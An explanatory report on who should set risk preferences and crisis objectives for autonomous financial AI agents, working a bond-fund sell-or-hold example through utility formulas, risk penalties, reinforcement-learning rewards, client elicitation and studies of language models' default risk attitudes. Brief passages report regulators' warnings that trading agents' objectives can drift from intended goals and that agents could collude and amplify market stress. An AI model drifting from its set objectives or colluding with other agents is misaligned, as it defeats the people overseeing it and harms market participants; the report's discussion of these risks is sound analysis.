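# Who should set risk preferences and crisis objectives for autonomous financial systems

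## Risk preferences, crisis objectives and the people who could set them

Autonomous financial systems, usually called agents, are AI systems that trade, lend, manage investments or move cash without a person approving each action. Every agent's decisions reflect some attitude to risk, whether or not anyone chose it. In a market crisis, an agent must also rank aims that are compatible on an ordinary day, such as earning a return, keeping a client's money safe and helping the market to keep working. Human fund managers have always faced the same choices, and the question of who should guide them arose before computers existed. But because nobody supervises an agent at the moment of the trade, anyone who wants a say in its choices must have it beforehand or have the power to step in.

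Suppose an agent runs a bond fund worth 100 on a day when bond prices are falling fast. It can sell now and lose 4 for certain. Or it can hold, with an 80% chance that prices recover and the fund loses nothing, and a 20% chance that the fund loses 15. The average loss from holding is 0.2 × 15 = 3. Holding therefore loses 1 less than selling on average, but 11 more in the bad case.

A risk preference is the amount of expected gain a decision-maker will give up to avoid a chance of loss. A risk-neutral agent ranks options only by their average outcome, so it holds. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower average for a surer outcome, and it sells if its aversion is strong enough to make certainty worth more than 1.

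Market data can help correct the 20% estimate. If the chance of the bad case rose above 4/15, or about 27%, a risk-neutral agent would sell too. If it fell to zero, nobody would pay 4 to escape it. Between those two points, two agents with identical forecasts can make opposite trades without either making a mistake, because they have different risk preferences. Those preferences have to come from a source other than market data.

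Copying human choices does not solve the problem. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose, they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Prospect Theory*, a section of the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, describes how people avoid risk over gains, seek it over losses, and feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. A manager who measures from today's 100 sees only losses and will be tempted to gamble on holding. If the fund had paid 90 for the same bonds and the manager measured from that price, selling would lock in a gain of 6 while holding could turn it into a loss of 5, so the manager would be tempted to sell, even though the bonds and the odds are the same. According to the textbook, prospect theory predicts human choices better than standard utility theory does, but that does not make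 it the best guide for an artificial agent.

A crisis objective is the ranking of aims that a system follows once someone, or the system itself, judges markets to be under stress. It differs from a risk preference, which weighs better and worse results for the fund, because it also determines whether the fund's results are the only ones that matter. The fund's mandate, meaning the written instruction on what the manager is to pursue and within what limits, might tell the agent to earn what it can without losing more than 10 in a year. In a sell-off, that instruction doesn't settle how much cash to keep for owners who want to leave, or whether the effect of a sale on other people's bonds should count at all.

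### Two meanings of stability

"Put stability before yield" is an incomplete instruction for a crisis because it requires opposite actions from the bond-fund agent depending on whose stability it refers to.

Portfolio safety means protecting one owner's money from loss. On that reading, the agent sells, and the fund's owners keep 96 for certain but give up 1 of average value. Market stability means the financial system can keep making payments, lending and trading under stress. On that reading, the agent may do better to hold, because selling adds bonds to a market that is short of buyers. One fund of 100 is too small to affect a large market, but many funds selling at once do affect it.

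In this example, holding for the market's sake costs the owners nothing on average, but they give up certainty and take on a 20% chance of losing 15, partly for the benefit of people who own no share of the fund. The sacrifice is plainer if the chance of the bad case is 30%. The average loss from holding is then 4.5, and owners whose agent holds pay 0.5 on average as well as bearing the risk.

Fire sales are one reason to take the market reading seriously. A fire sale is forced or hurried selling that lowers prices and so harms others who hold the same asset. Borrowing is a common cause. When prices fall, investors in debt sell to pay some of it down, which lowers prices further. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, describes a recent case. Hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing amplified a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the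 US midterm elections. The damage did not spread far to other markets, but the committee warned that a more severe shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

A run is a mass withdrawal in which each person withdraws because they expect others to. Those who withdraw early get their cash, which leaves those who stay with a larger share of the assets the fund could not sell at a good price. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes a simulated fund whose investors were driven by Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. These investors all withdrew even when economic conditions gave them no reason to.

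Runs also complicate the advice to hold. If the bond fund's owners withdraw their money because the agent did not sell, the fund may have to sell later and faster, in which case the delay would not help the market.

### Who touches the chain

The textbook raises the same problem about a diagnostic program that a company sells to a doctor. The program's advice could reflect the values of society, the company, the doctor or the patient, and these may differ widely. Finance has a similar set of parties, involved at different stages from training a model to executing a trade.

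That path mostly begins outside the financial firm. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of the financial firms surveyed said they run internal workflows built on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a few developers train and many others adapt. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides the financial agent into four layers. The first takes in data such as prices and news, a reasoning engine interprets the data, a strategy layer proposes an action, and an execution and control layer places the order and enforces limits. Six candidates could shape the agent's final action.

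| Candidate | Where it touches the chain | What it can settle for the bond fund |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training of the underlying model | Which way the model leans when its instructions leave the choice open |
| Client | The choice of fund, or the goals given to a personal agent | How much average return to give up for safety |
| Firm | The agent's objective, its instructions and the limits around it | The size of loss at which the agent must sell |
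| Public authority | Rules on controls before trading, and intervention during a crisis | Whether effects on the market count, and how much |
| People exposed to the losses | The far end, after the trade | Nothing directly, unless someone else gives them a voice |
| The system itself | Learning and reasoning while it runs | Whatever the others left open |

Some of these rows cover more than one party. The bond fund has many owners and a single agent, so "the client" may include a pensioner who wants the sale and a thirty-year-old who would rather hold. A firm also includes several people. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private body through which banks and investors set standards for wholesale markets. Its review *AI in Trading* (2026) calls for two named humans for every trading agent: an owner of the code and a business owner who oversees its use and risk. These two people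 may want different things from the agent.

Public authorities already regulate the last layer. As FMSB explains, rules on algorithmic trading require firms to put controls such as price collars, maximum order sizes and risk limits between a model's output and the market. These controls limit the damage an agent can do but don't set its objectives. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that simulation work by central banks could explore whether agents' objective functions, the formulas they try to maximise, might include public policy objectives. She offered this as a subject for research and did not propose a rule.

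The people exposed to the losses have the least say of anyone in the chain. They include the fund's owners, who at least chose it, and outsiders who don't sign the mandate, such as other holders of the same bonds, companies that need to borrow while the market is in trouble, and taxpayers if a rescue follows. The textbook sets a modest minimum for people in this position: builders should take their preferences into account, or at least tell them whose preferences the system uses.

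The table includes the system as a candidate because it can influence its own risk preferences, even though few people think a trading program has a right to its own view of risk. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to its trading results can develop an attitude to risk that no one specified, and Breeden warned of agents whose objectives drift from their original goals. The same distinction between influence and rights applies throughout the table. For example, a developer's control over training gives it power over the bond fund's choice, but does not establish whether it ought to use that power.

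Firms and regulators disagree about who should be accountable for the results of AI. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed them, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors more often wanted responsibility to be decided case by case. The question covered responsibility after the event rather than authority to set a preference beforehand, but a party that expects no blame has less reason to set that preference carefully.

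### What agents did in finance by late 2026

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms and regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Among the firms, 52% were using agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% past the pilot stage. The overall share was 57% among fintechs, 45% among traditional institutions and 28% among regulators.

Those numbers need caution because participation was voluntary, firms rated their own progress, and the sample leans towards smaller institutions and probably towards keen adopters. The definition also covers any system that pursues a goal through its own sequence of steps, so an agent that writes software or sorts documents counts as much as one that sells bonds. Answers about particular uses suggest that agents of the first kind are far more common. Three quarters of firms were piloting or using AI in software development, compared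 with about four in ten in trading and portfolio work, although both figures cover AI of any sort, not just agents.

By the industry's own account, agents like the one in the bond-fund example did not yet exist in the large wholesale markets in early 2026. FMSB reported in February that AI in trading usually works in small modules of larger systems, where it forecasts prices, estimates how easily an asset will sell or recommends a venue. Human traders supervise these systems and can intervene. As far as FMSB understood, generative AI, the family that includes chatbots, was not placing trades directly. Citing the FMSB review in June, Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for "lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", but that this could change quickly. The evidence comes from discussions with FMSB's own members, who know their systems better than any outsider but also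 have an interest in describing them as well controlled.

Even when humans supervise the system, someone has to set its risk preferences. Suppose the bond fund's firm forbids any position with more than a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 or more. That limit forces the sale, whatever the model recommends. A risk committee set the fund's risk preference months earlier when it chose that limit as a number in a control system, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice between the fund's owners and the market.

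Officials grew more worried over the year. In April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the financial sector's use of generative and agentic AI did not yet pose a systemic risk, but that the risks would probably grow, perhaps quickly. By November the committee was pointing to more sophisticated agents and to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to keep them to the objectives that developers and users intend. It discussed those incidents under operational risk, alongside cyber attacks and cloud outages, not as trading failures. Earlier that month one of its members, Jonathan Hall, had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

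Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected a slower change, saying that the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have a personal stake in that forecast, but it is consistent with what FMSB found.

Consumers may hand over decisions to AI agents sooner than dealers do. Breeden noted that, in June, shoppers and merchants still used agents mainly for recommendations and a human made the payment, but technology firms and payment systems were working to automate that step. Research by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, found in July that about a fifth of UK adults, roughly 11 million people, were likely to use an AI that acts independently within goals they set, according to Arab48's *القرار للوكلاء* (2026). Because these consumers would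 state the goals themselves, their claim as clients would amount to more than a line in a fund's paperwork.

Agents already trade without supervision outside the big firms. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist in Calgary with no trading experience describes building one with an AI coding tool. It runs around the clock on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and uses a language model to decide when a price is wrong. AI agents reportedly operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, one of these markets. The hydrologist's system has no outside client and no risk committee. It sizes its bets by the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for staking the share of wealth that maximizes long-run growth, and using that formula commits the system to a particular attitude to risk.

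## How a risk preference is written into a financial system

The Kelly criterion, which sizes the Calgary trader's bets, is one of several formulas that turn an attitude to risk into something a machine can compute. Each formula needs at least one number that somebody has to choose. A different number or formula can reverse the bond-fund agent's choice between selling for a certain 96 and holding for an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 85.

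### Expected utility

Expected utility theory gives every possible final amount of wealth, w, a score u(w), multiplies each score by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. For a risk-averse agent the scores rise more and more slowly as wealth grows, so a loss of 10 takes away more than a gain of 10 adds. A common formula is constant relative risk aversion, under which an agent treats the same percentage gamble the same way however rich it is:

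u(w) = w^(1 − g) / (1 − g), or log w when g = 1

The number g is the degree of risk aversion. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents presents utility theory as an account of how a rational agent should choose, derived from a set of axioms, but those axioms leave g open. Utility scores mean little on their own, so economists convert them back into money as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent would rank level with the gamble. For holding the bonds, it is

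[0.8 × 100^(1 − g) + 0.2 × 85^(1 − g)]^(1 / (1 − g))

| g | Holding is worth a certain | Choice, when selling gives 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk neutral) | 97.0 | Hold |
| 1 (Kelly criterion) | 96.8 | Hold |
| 2 | 96.6 | Hold |
| 4 | 96.1 | Hold |
| 5 | 95.9 | Sell |

The choice flips at a g of about 4.5.

The formula also needs a figure for wealth. The table treats the fund as everything its owner has. If the owner has another 900 in the bank, selling leaves 996 in total, the bad case leaves 985, and the agent holds until g reaches about 48. An adviser that counts only the fund and one that counts the client's whole wealth can use the same g and trade in opposite directions.

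### Penalties for risk

Mean-variance scoring takes the average return and subtracts a charge for how widely the return varies:

score = average return − θ × variance

*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes the mean-variance framework as the most popular among robo-advisers, the firms whose software manages retail portfolios. The framework scores each choice as its average return minus θ times its variance, so a higher θ means more aversion to risk. Holding the bonds has an average return of −0.03 and a variance of 0.0036, while selling them returns −0.04 with no variance. The agent therefore sells once θ exceeds 0.01/0.0036, or about 2.8. If a programmer records the same returns in percentage points, the threshold becomes 0.028, so a θ without its units is meaningless. Alsabah and colleagues simulated retail investors with values of θ from 2.2 to 8.3, and the agent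 would sell at about nine in ten of those values.

Variance counts unexpected gains as risk. A gamble with an 80% chance of 94 and a 20% chance of 109 has the same average as holding the bonds, 97, and the same variance, so this method scores the two equally, even though holding could lose 15 and the gamble at most 6. Some firms adjust for this. According to the same account, Schwab's robo-adviser gave losses twice the weight of equal gains. As in prospect theory, the effect of that rule on the bond fund depends on the reference point. Measured from today's value of 100, holding scores −6 and selling −8, so the agent holds. Measured from a purchase price of 90, the two options tie.

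Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. Take the worst 20%. For holding, those are the cases in which prices don't recover, so the expected shortfall is 15. For selling it is 4, because the sale costs 4 in every case. With a weight k on this measure, the score is

score = −(average loss) − k × (expected shortfall)

Holding scores −3 − 15k and selling scores −4 − 4k, so the agent sells once k exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. The share of cases included in the expected shortfall matters as much as the weight k. If the shortfall is averaged over the worst 40% of cases, half of which end in full recovery, the expected shortfall of holding drops to 7.5 and the threshold for k rises to about 0.29.

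Value-at-risk, a closely related measure, is the loss that a position will not exceed in a given share of cases. At the 80% level the value-at-risk of holding is zero, since the fund loses nothing in exactly 80% of cases, and an agent with this penalty would hold however heavily the penalty is weighted. At the 81% level the value-at-risk jumps to 15. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) treats both measures as members of one family, each of which distorts the probabilities before averaging the losses. Among members that count a certain loss in full, the bond-fund agent sells if the distorted chance of the bad case is above 4/15, the same threshold that a risk-neutral agent applies to the undistorted chance. Expected shortfall over the worst 20% raises the chance of the bad case from 20% to 100%,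 while value-at-risk at the 80% level lowers it to zero.

### Hard limits on loss

A limit removes options instead of scoring them. The risk committee's one-in-ten limit on losses of 10 or more, for instance, becomes a condition on the agent's search for return:

maximise average return, subject to P(loss of 10 or more) ≤ 10%

The 10% limit forces the agent to sell, while a 25% limit would let it hold. Under the 10% limit, no potential gain can justify the risk, so the agent would sell even if a recovery would take the fund to 130.

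If the agent can sell part of the fund at the same proportional cost, the methods also lead it to sell different amounts. Selling a share s reduces the loss in the bad case to 15 − 11s, so a cap of 10 on the worst loss requires the agent to sell 5/11 of the fund, or about 45%. Under a variance penalty, the agent sells gradually more as θ rises, and at θ = 5 it keeps 28% of the bonds. Under an expected-shortfall penalty, the agent switches from selling nothing to selling the whole fund when k passes 1/11.

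Limits can also be impossible to meet. If prices have already dropped so far that selling would mean a loss of 12, no action keeps the loss under 10. The agent then needs another rule for choosing between breaches, and whoever writes that rule is setting a risk preference for the worst days.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The designer writes the reward, and the system learns the trading rule during training. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard version for shares, in which the agent observes the market, trades, receives a reward based on portfolio performance and learns to maximise the expected total reward. If the reward is profit alone, the agent is trained to be risk-neutral, and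 the bond-fund agent learns to hold.

A designer who wants caution has to put it in the reward, and small details of the reward can matter. In one experiment, *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a reward equal to profit minus a penalty for buying shares whose turbulence index, a measure of price swings, was above a threshold. Cautious investors had lower thresholds. The penalty applies only to purchases, so it would not affect the bond-fund agent, which already owns its bonds.

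Intermediate rewards can also change the agent's final choice. During training, Liu and colleagues penalise the agent at each step for any shortfall below its starting wealth, then give a final reward based on the chosen risk measure. Suppose the bonds dip to 94 before they either recover or fall further, and the final reward is the average result. Selling scores −4 at the intermediate step and −4 at the end, for a total of −8, while holding scores −6 and then −3, for a total of −9. The agent therefore sells, even though holding has the better final reward.

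### Mandates in plain language

Firms can also instruct a language model in words. "Put safety of capital first and avoid unnecessary risk" contains no g, θ or k, so the model has to decide whether a 20% chance of losing 15 is unnecessary. Even a numerical limit may be ambiguous. A ban on losing more than 10 in a year could apply to the worst case, so that the agent must sell at least 45% of the fund, or to the average loss, so that it can hold everything.

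Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how language models turn a stated risk preference into a portfolio. They described 100 US households to seven models, changing only the household's willingness to take risk on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended share of stocks by 5.3 percentage points in the least responsive model and 7.8 in the most responsive. At a rating of 0, two of the models recommended no stocks for any client, whatever their age or wealth. A firm that switches models can therefore change how much risk its clients take, even if the mandate stays the same.

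When the instructions don't fully specify a risk preference, the system's behavior depends partly on the model's defaults. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that, with no investor described, GPT answered risk questionnaires as a moderately aggressive investor, Gemini as a moderate one and Llama as a more conservative one, though all three adjusted when told to answer as someone with a different risk tolerance. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that newer models were mostly closer to risk neutrality.

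### Asking the client

Few clients could state their own g or θ, so somebody has to estimate it. Robo-advisers usually start with a questionnaire. Alsabah and colleagues report that Wealthfront, an early robo-adviser, asked clients how they would react to a large market loss and whether they cared more about gains, losses or both equally. They point out that an imagined loss doesn't provoke the emotions of a real one. They also cite a study in which six standard questionnaires gave only weakly related scores for the same investor.

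People don't answer consistently over time either. Bakshi and colleagues used data from a US household survey in which 3,712 people answered the same four-level question about financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and 41% of households chose a different level. The 2008 crash fell between the interviews, so some people's preferences probably did change. But in a laboratory study with no crisis between the measurements, about a third of the Berlin participants moved by two points or more on a ten-point scale over six months.

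Clients' inconsistent answers change the advice they receive. When the researchers gave the seven models 800 real household profiles and replaced only the 2007 answer with the 2009 one, the recommended stock share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average. For households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 4 points at most. The average change was 20 points for clients under 40, twice that for clients over 60, partly because younger clients changed their answers more often and partly because the models capped older clients' stock holdings regardless of their answers.

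How far the advice should move depends on how much the answer reveals. Classical test theory, the statistics of measuring people with imperfect questions, gives a formula:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, 0.47, and R² is the share of its variation that facts such as age and income already predict, 0.21. The result is 0.33, so a one-level rise in a client's questionnaire answer should raise the estimate of their attitude by a third of a level. The models changed their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as that discount would allow. This comparison assumes that each model's response to an answer labelled "very reliable" shows how much it would change its advice for a real difference in attitude. It also depends on ρ. At 0.8, a higher reliability than in any single-question retest the researchers knew of, most of the excess disappears and one model's changes in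 advice become statistically consistent with the discount.

Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but it also raised the average stock recommendation for clients who had refused all financial risk from 4% to 22%. A follow-up question worked better. In a test with scripted replies, a one-level change in the answer moved advice by 33.5 points. When the adviser asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the movement fell to 1.9 points, while clients who confirmed the change still got fully adjusted advice. Real clients are less clear, so this is a best case. Even so, the follow-up question separates errors from changes of mind, which a general warning cannot do.

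Economists often prefer to infer risk aversion from choices between gambles. They offer a fixed gamble against a rising series of sure amounts and note where the person switches. The answers have to be precise. In the bond fund example, a client who would swap the gamble for 96.13 has a g of 4, and one who would accept 95.88 has a g of 5. The agent holds for the first client and sells for the second, although their answers differ by only a quarter of one per cent of the fund.

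*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) concludes that hypothetical gambles are a poor basis for calibrating an agent, because the results shift with the size of the stakes, the probabilities and the context. Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which a single simple risk curve doesn't easily explain. The paper considers blunt questions about general willingness to take risks more promising, citing a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. Such answers may separate cautious clients from bold ones, but they are too coarse to determine whether an agent's g should be 4 or 5.

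Liu and colleagues try to learn more about a client's risk preference from choices between gambles by allowing for mistaken choices. Their method shows the client two portfolios, each described by eleven points on its range of gains and losses, and asks which one they prefer. It then updates the probability of each risk measure on a fixed list and picks the next question to separate the leading candidates. In simulations with 100 large US stocks, it identified the right measure even when the simulated client chose against their own preference one time in ten. The proof requires only that clients choose what they prefer more often than not. Simulations cannot show whether real people comparing two rows of eleven figures would meet even that condition.

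### Learning from past trades

Trades avoid one weakness of questionnaires, since real money was at stake. In Alsabah and colleagues' model, a robo-adviser starts without knowing the client's θ. Each month it either asks the client to pick a portfolio or invests on its current estimate. Each θ has its own best portfolio, so the adviser can infer θ from the client's pick, and it averages several picks because clients make mistakes. Asking takes the client's time, which the researchers value at 0.08% of the portfolio by dividing an hour of median US pay by an average account of $37,500.

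In 10,000 simulated runs, five picks in each market state were enough for the adviser to get results, within about two years, close to those of one that knew θ from the start. Its estimates of θ were still rough. For a client in the middle of the scale, which runs from 2.2 to 8.3, the errors built into the simulation imply that the average of five picks is typically off by about 0.8.

The adviser also knows least about the client when markets are in crisis. The simulation lets clients have a different θ in calm, middling and volatile markets, so the adviser cannot infer a client's θ in a crash from picks made in calm months. Each simulated state lasts about a year on average, which leaves time to ask the client, but a real sell-off may be over in days. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019) notes that clients may exaggerate their risk aversion after a market fall, so an adviser that consults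 them too often can serve them worse.

Other methods start from a record of past trades. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert acted optimally, or nearly so, and searches for the reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020) similarly assumes that each portfolio solves a mean-variance problem and looks for the risk preference that fits. It used 18 months of daily robo-adviser portfolios and ten years of quarterly holdings from seven mutual funds. If a manager was instead following an index, avoiding tax or copying a rival, the method would still produce an estimate, but the estimate would not reflect the manager's risk preference.

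A record of trades usually has more than one explanation. If the bond fund's owner sells, an observer can conclude that g is above 4.5 only if the owner believed the chance of the bad case was 20%. An owner with no risk aversion would also have sold if they had put that chance at 30%. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward could be identified exactly if some known way of behaving had an expected reward of zero in every situation. For a fund, that might mean leaving everything in cash. Whoever assigns cash a reward of zero has then supplied part of the preference that the method was meant to discover.

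Even a perfect inference from a client's behaviour may recover the wrong preference. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes the preferences people state, those their behaviour reveals, and the "deep" preferences that would best serve their values. A client who sold in panic in the last crash has revealed a high θ, but may be hiring an agent to avoid panic selling again.

### Language models as stand-ins for clients

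One way to set a risk preference is to ask a language model what a particular client would want. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2024) asked 1,272 people in the US to rate stocks, bonds and cash from 1 to 5, and put the same questions to GPT-4, released in 2023. When the prompt gave no details about the investor, 83% of the model's responses most resembled those of young people with high incomes, a group that made up less than 30% of the population. When the prompt specified gender, age band and income band, the model's ratings correlated with the human ones at about 70%.

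That figure describes groups, not individual clients, because the researchers averaged the ratings of three assets within eight demographic groups and compared the 24 averages. Some of the agreement arises because both the people and the model preferred stocks to bonds and bonds to cash. Within a single asset, the match was good for stocks (0.78) and cash (0.77) but weaker for bonds (0.58), where the model's ratings were wrongly higher for women than for men.

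Individuals also differed more than the groups did. The published standard errors imply a typical spread of about 0.9 points among people in the same group, while the highest and lowest group averages for stocks were only 0.7 points apart. A model given a client's age, sex and income may therefore describe the average person in that group fairly well and still be badly wrong about the client. Its answers are also more consistent than people's. When Fedyk and colleagues asked for pairwise comparisons, 98.7% of the AI responses formed a consistent ranking, compared with 84.4% of the human ones. The people who answered inconsistently often lacked financial knowledge, and an adviser relying on the model would miss that they needed an explanation.

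### Changing the objective in a crisis

Each of these methods can produce a fixed attitude to risk. A crisis objective has to change with the state of the market, and programmers can write that change as a variable weight, a strict ranking of aims or a switch to a different policy.

A moving weight changes with a stress indicator, z, such as an index of price swings. Alsabah and colleagues use one when they give a client a separate θ for each market state, and Liu and colleagues let the whole risk measure depend on the market regime. The bond fund's weight on expected shortfall could be k = 0.05 + 0.01z, and then the agent would hold on calm days and sell once z passes 4.1.

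That rule protects the portfolio. To protect the market as well, the designer has to add a penalty for harm to others, with its own weight, m. Suppose that selling would cost other bondholders 2 in total, that holding would cost them nothing, and that k is 0.2. Holding then scores −6, and selling scores −4.8 − 2m. The agent sells if m is below 0.6 and holds if it is above. The two meanings of stability now have separate weights, so raising k favours selling and raising m favours holding. The formula doesn't specify how the agent should determine what its sale costs other people.

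A strict ranking of aims avoids having to set how much of one aim is worth giving up for another. The agent satisfies the highest aim first and considers the next only to choose among the options that remain, so a lower aim has an influence only where someone has defined how much of the higher one is enough. Suppose the fund's owners come first and the market second. If the top aim is to make the worst loss as small as possible, the agent sells everything, since that caps the loss at 4, and ignores the effect on the market. If the top aim is only to keep the worst loss to 10, the agent sells 45% of the fund and stops, because selling more would harm the market.

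A switch replaces the whole policy when a trigger fires:

if z ≥ z*, follow the crisis policy; otherwise follow the normal one

The crisis policy might require the bond-fund agent to sell, stop trading or wait for a person. Firms can test each policy separately and tell clients in advance what it will do, which is harder with a weight that shifts every minute. However, a single threshold can switch the agent back and forth between policies when z hovers around it. A lower threshold for switching back prevents this but keeps the crisis policy running after the stress that triggered it has eased.

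All of these designs need a way to detect the start of a crisis, but the research models mostly take this ability for granted. In Alsabah and colleagues' simulation, the robo-adviser always observes which of the three market states applies. In *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each investor has a different turbulence threshold, so two agents could classify the same prices differently and only one of them would apply its normal rules.

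Any threshold will produce some errors. Suppose one trading day in a hundred belongs to a real crisis, and an indicator catches 90% of those days but also fires on 5% of ordinary ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be genuine. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more crises. If the crisis policy is to hold bonds to protect the market, false alarms expose the fund's owners to losses with no public benefit, while missed crises expose other bondholders to the effects of the fund's sale. The choice of z* therefore affects how losses from errors are divided between the fund's owners and other bondholders.

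An indicator can also miss a crisis. If the bond fund's owners start a run while bond prices are still steady, an index of price swings will not register it. A mandate in words, such as "in a crisis, put the market first", can apply to cases that no index covers, but it leaves the language model to decide what counts as a crisis. If a firm or a public authority declared the crisis instead, a person would decide when the objective changes, but would have to do so before the agent sold.

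## The risk attitudes models acquire in training, and the developer's claim to set them

A language model managing bonds has to sell or hold them even if it receives no instruction about risk, and its training has given it some tendency towards one or the other. The developer handles the model before any client, firm or regulator does, so it is the first party that could set this default on purpose. Its claim to do so depends partly on whether the default is a fixed trait of the model, which the developer is well placed to correct, or a prediction of what the user wants, which the user can correct better.

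### Default attitudes before anyone sets one

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 language models five standard tests of risk preference, repeating each question 100 times. In the first two, the models described themselves as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the third, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. In the fourth, it chose among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. In the last, it divided $100 between a share index fund, with an average return of 9.08% and a standard deviation of 17.93%, and Treasury bonds, with an average return of 4.25% and a standard deviation of 1.98%.

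Many models called themselves risk-averse, but average ratings ranged from 0 to 8.11 on the 0 to 10 scale. Models that called themselves risk-loving generally took more risk than those that called themselves risk-averse. Multiplying the stakes by 100 hardly changed the ranking of the models in the portfolio test, but in the two gambling tests the original ranking explained only about half of the variation in the new one.

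These results show that a firm can change how cautious its agent is by changing the model. They are weaker evidence that each model has a settled attitude to risk, because a fixed program asked the same question 100 times will tend to give the same answer, whatever the reason for it.

A cautious answer can also mean that the model overestimates the danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate that error from a dislike of risk. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden winds, sorted patients by urgency and divided a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers compared decisions at the same danger rating, so a model didn't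 count as cautious merely because it rated the danger higher.

Five of the six models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was 0.33, too low to distinguish from chance with only six models. The triage and portfolio rankings were identical for all six. A bank could learn something about how a model will trade from how it behaves elsewhere, but one serious exception among six models is a high failure rate for a screening test.

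The separation of belief from attitude relies on the models' own danger ratings. In the drone task, the models gave these ratings after the flight, so the ratings may partly reflect how the flight had gone. Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did. They suggested that alignment training, which developers use to make models behave acceptably, had reduced the variety. But six models would probably cover a narrower range than 100 people anyway, and the experiment didn't vary the training.

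### What tuning for good conduct does to caution

Ouyang and colleagues varied the training by fine-tuning five models, which means they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. The examples came from a standard collection meant to teach harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, with about 60 question-and-answer pairs for each principle. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer declines to help. Tuning on each of the three sets made the model more cautious, although the word "risk" appeared only in some of the harmlessness questions.

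The researchers looked most closely at Mistral-7B, a small open model with few safeguards. After tuning on all three principles, it called itself risk-averse every time. Its choices correspond to a value of g, the degree of risk aversion in the expected-utility formula, if we treat the money in each question as the model's whole wealth and its average answer as a single choice.

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning | Implied g before | Implied g after |
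|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from $10 | $5.65 staked | $1.05 staked | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Six gambles | About the fourth-safest | The second-safest | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.2 to 3.5 |
| Portfolio | 58% in shares | 35% in shares | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The model was more cautious after tuning in every test, but its measured starting level varied between tests. The untuned model has a g of 0.1 on one question and 2.6 on another, so no single g describes it. The bond-fund agent sells when g passes about 4.5. With the g values from the first two tests, it would hold the bonds both before and after tuning. On the portfolio test, tuning brings g so close to the threshold that approximations in the calculation could affect whether the agent sells.

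The bet is also ambiguous. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model would stake everything. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model would stake nothing. The tuned model staked none of its $100. Under the first reading, that choice requires a g of about 12 or more, even allowing for rounding to whole dollars. Tuning may have changed how the model read the question as well as how much risk it would accept.

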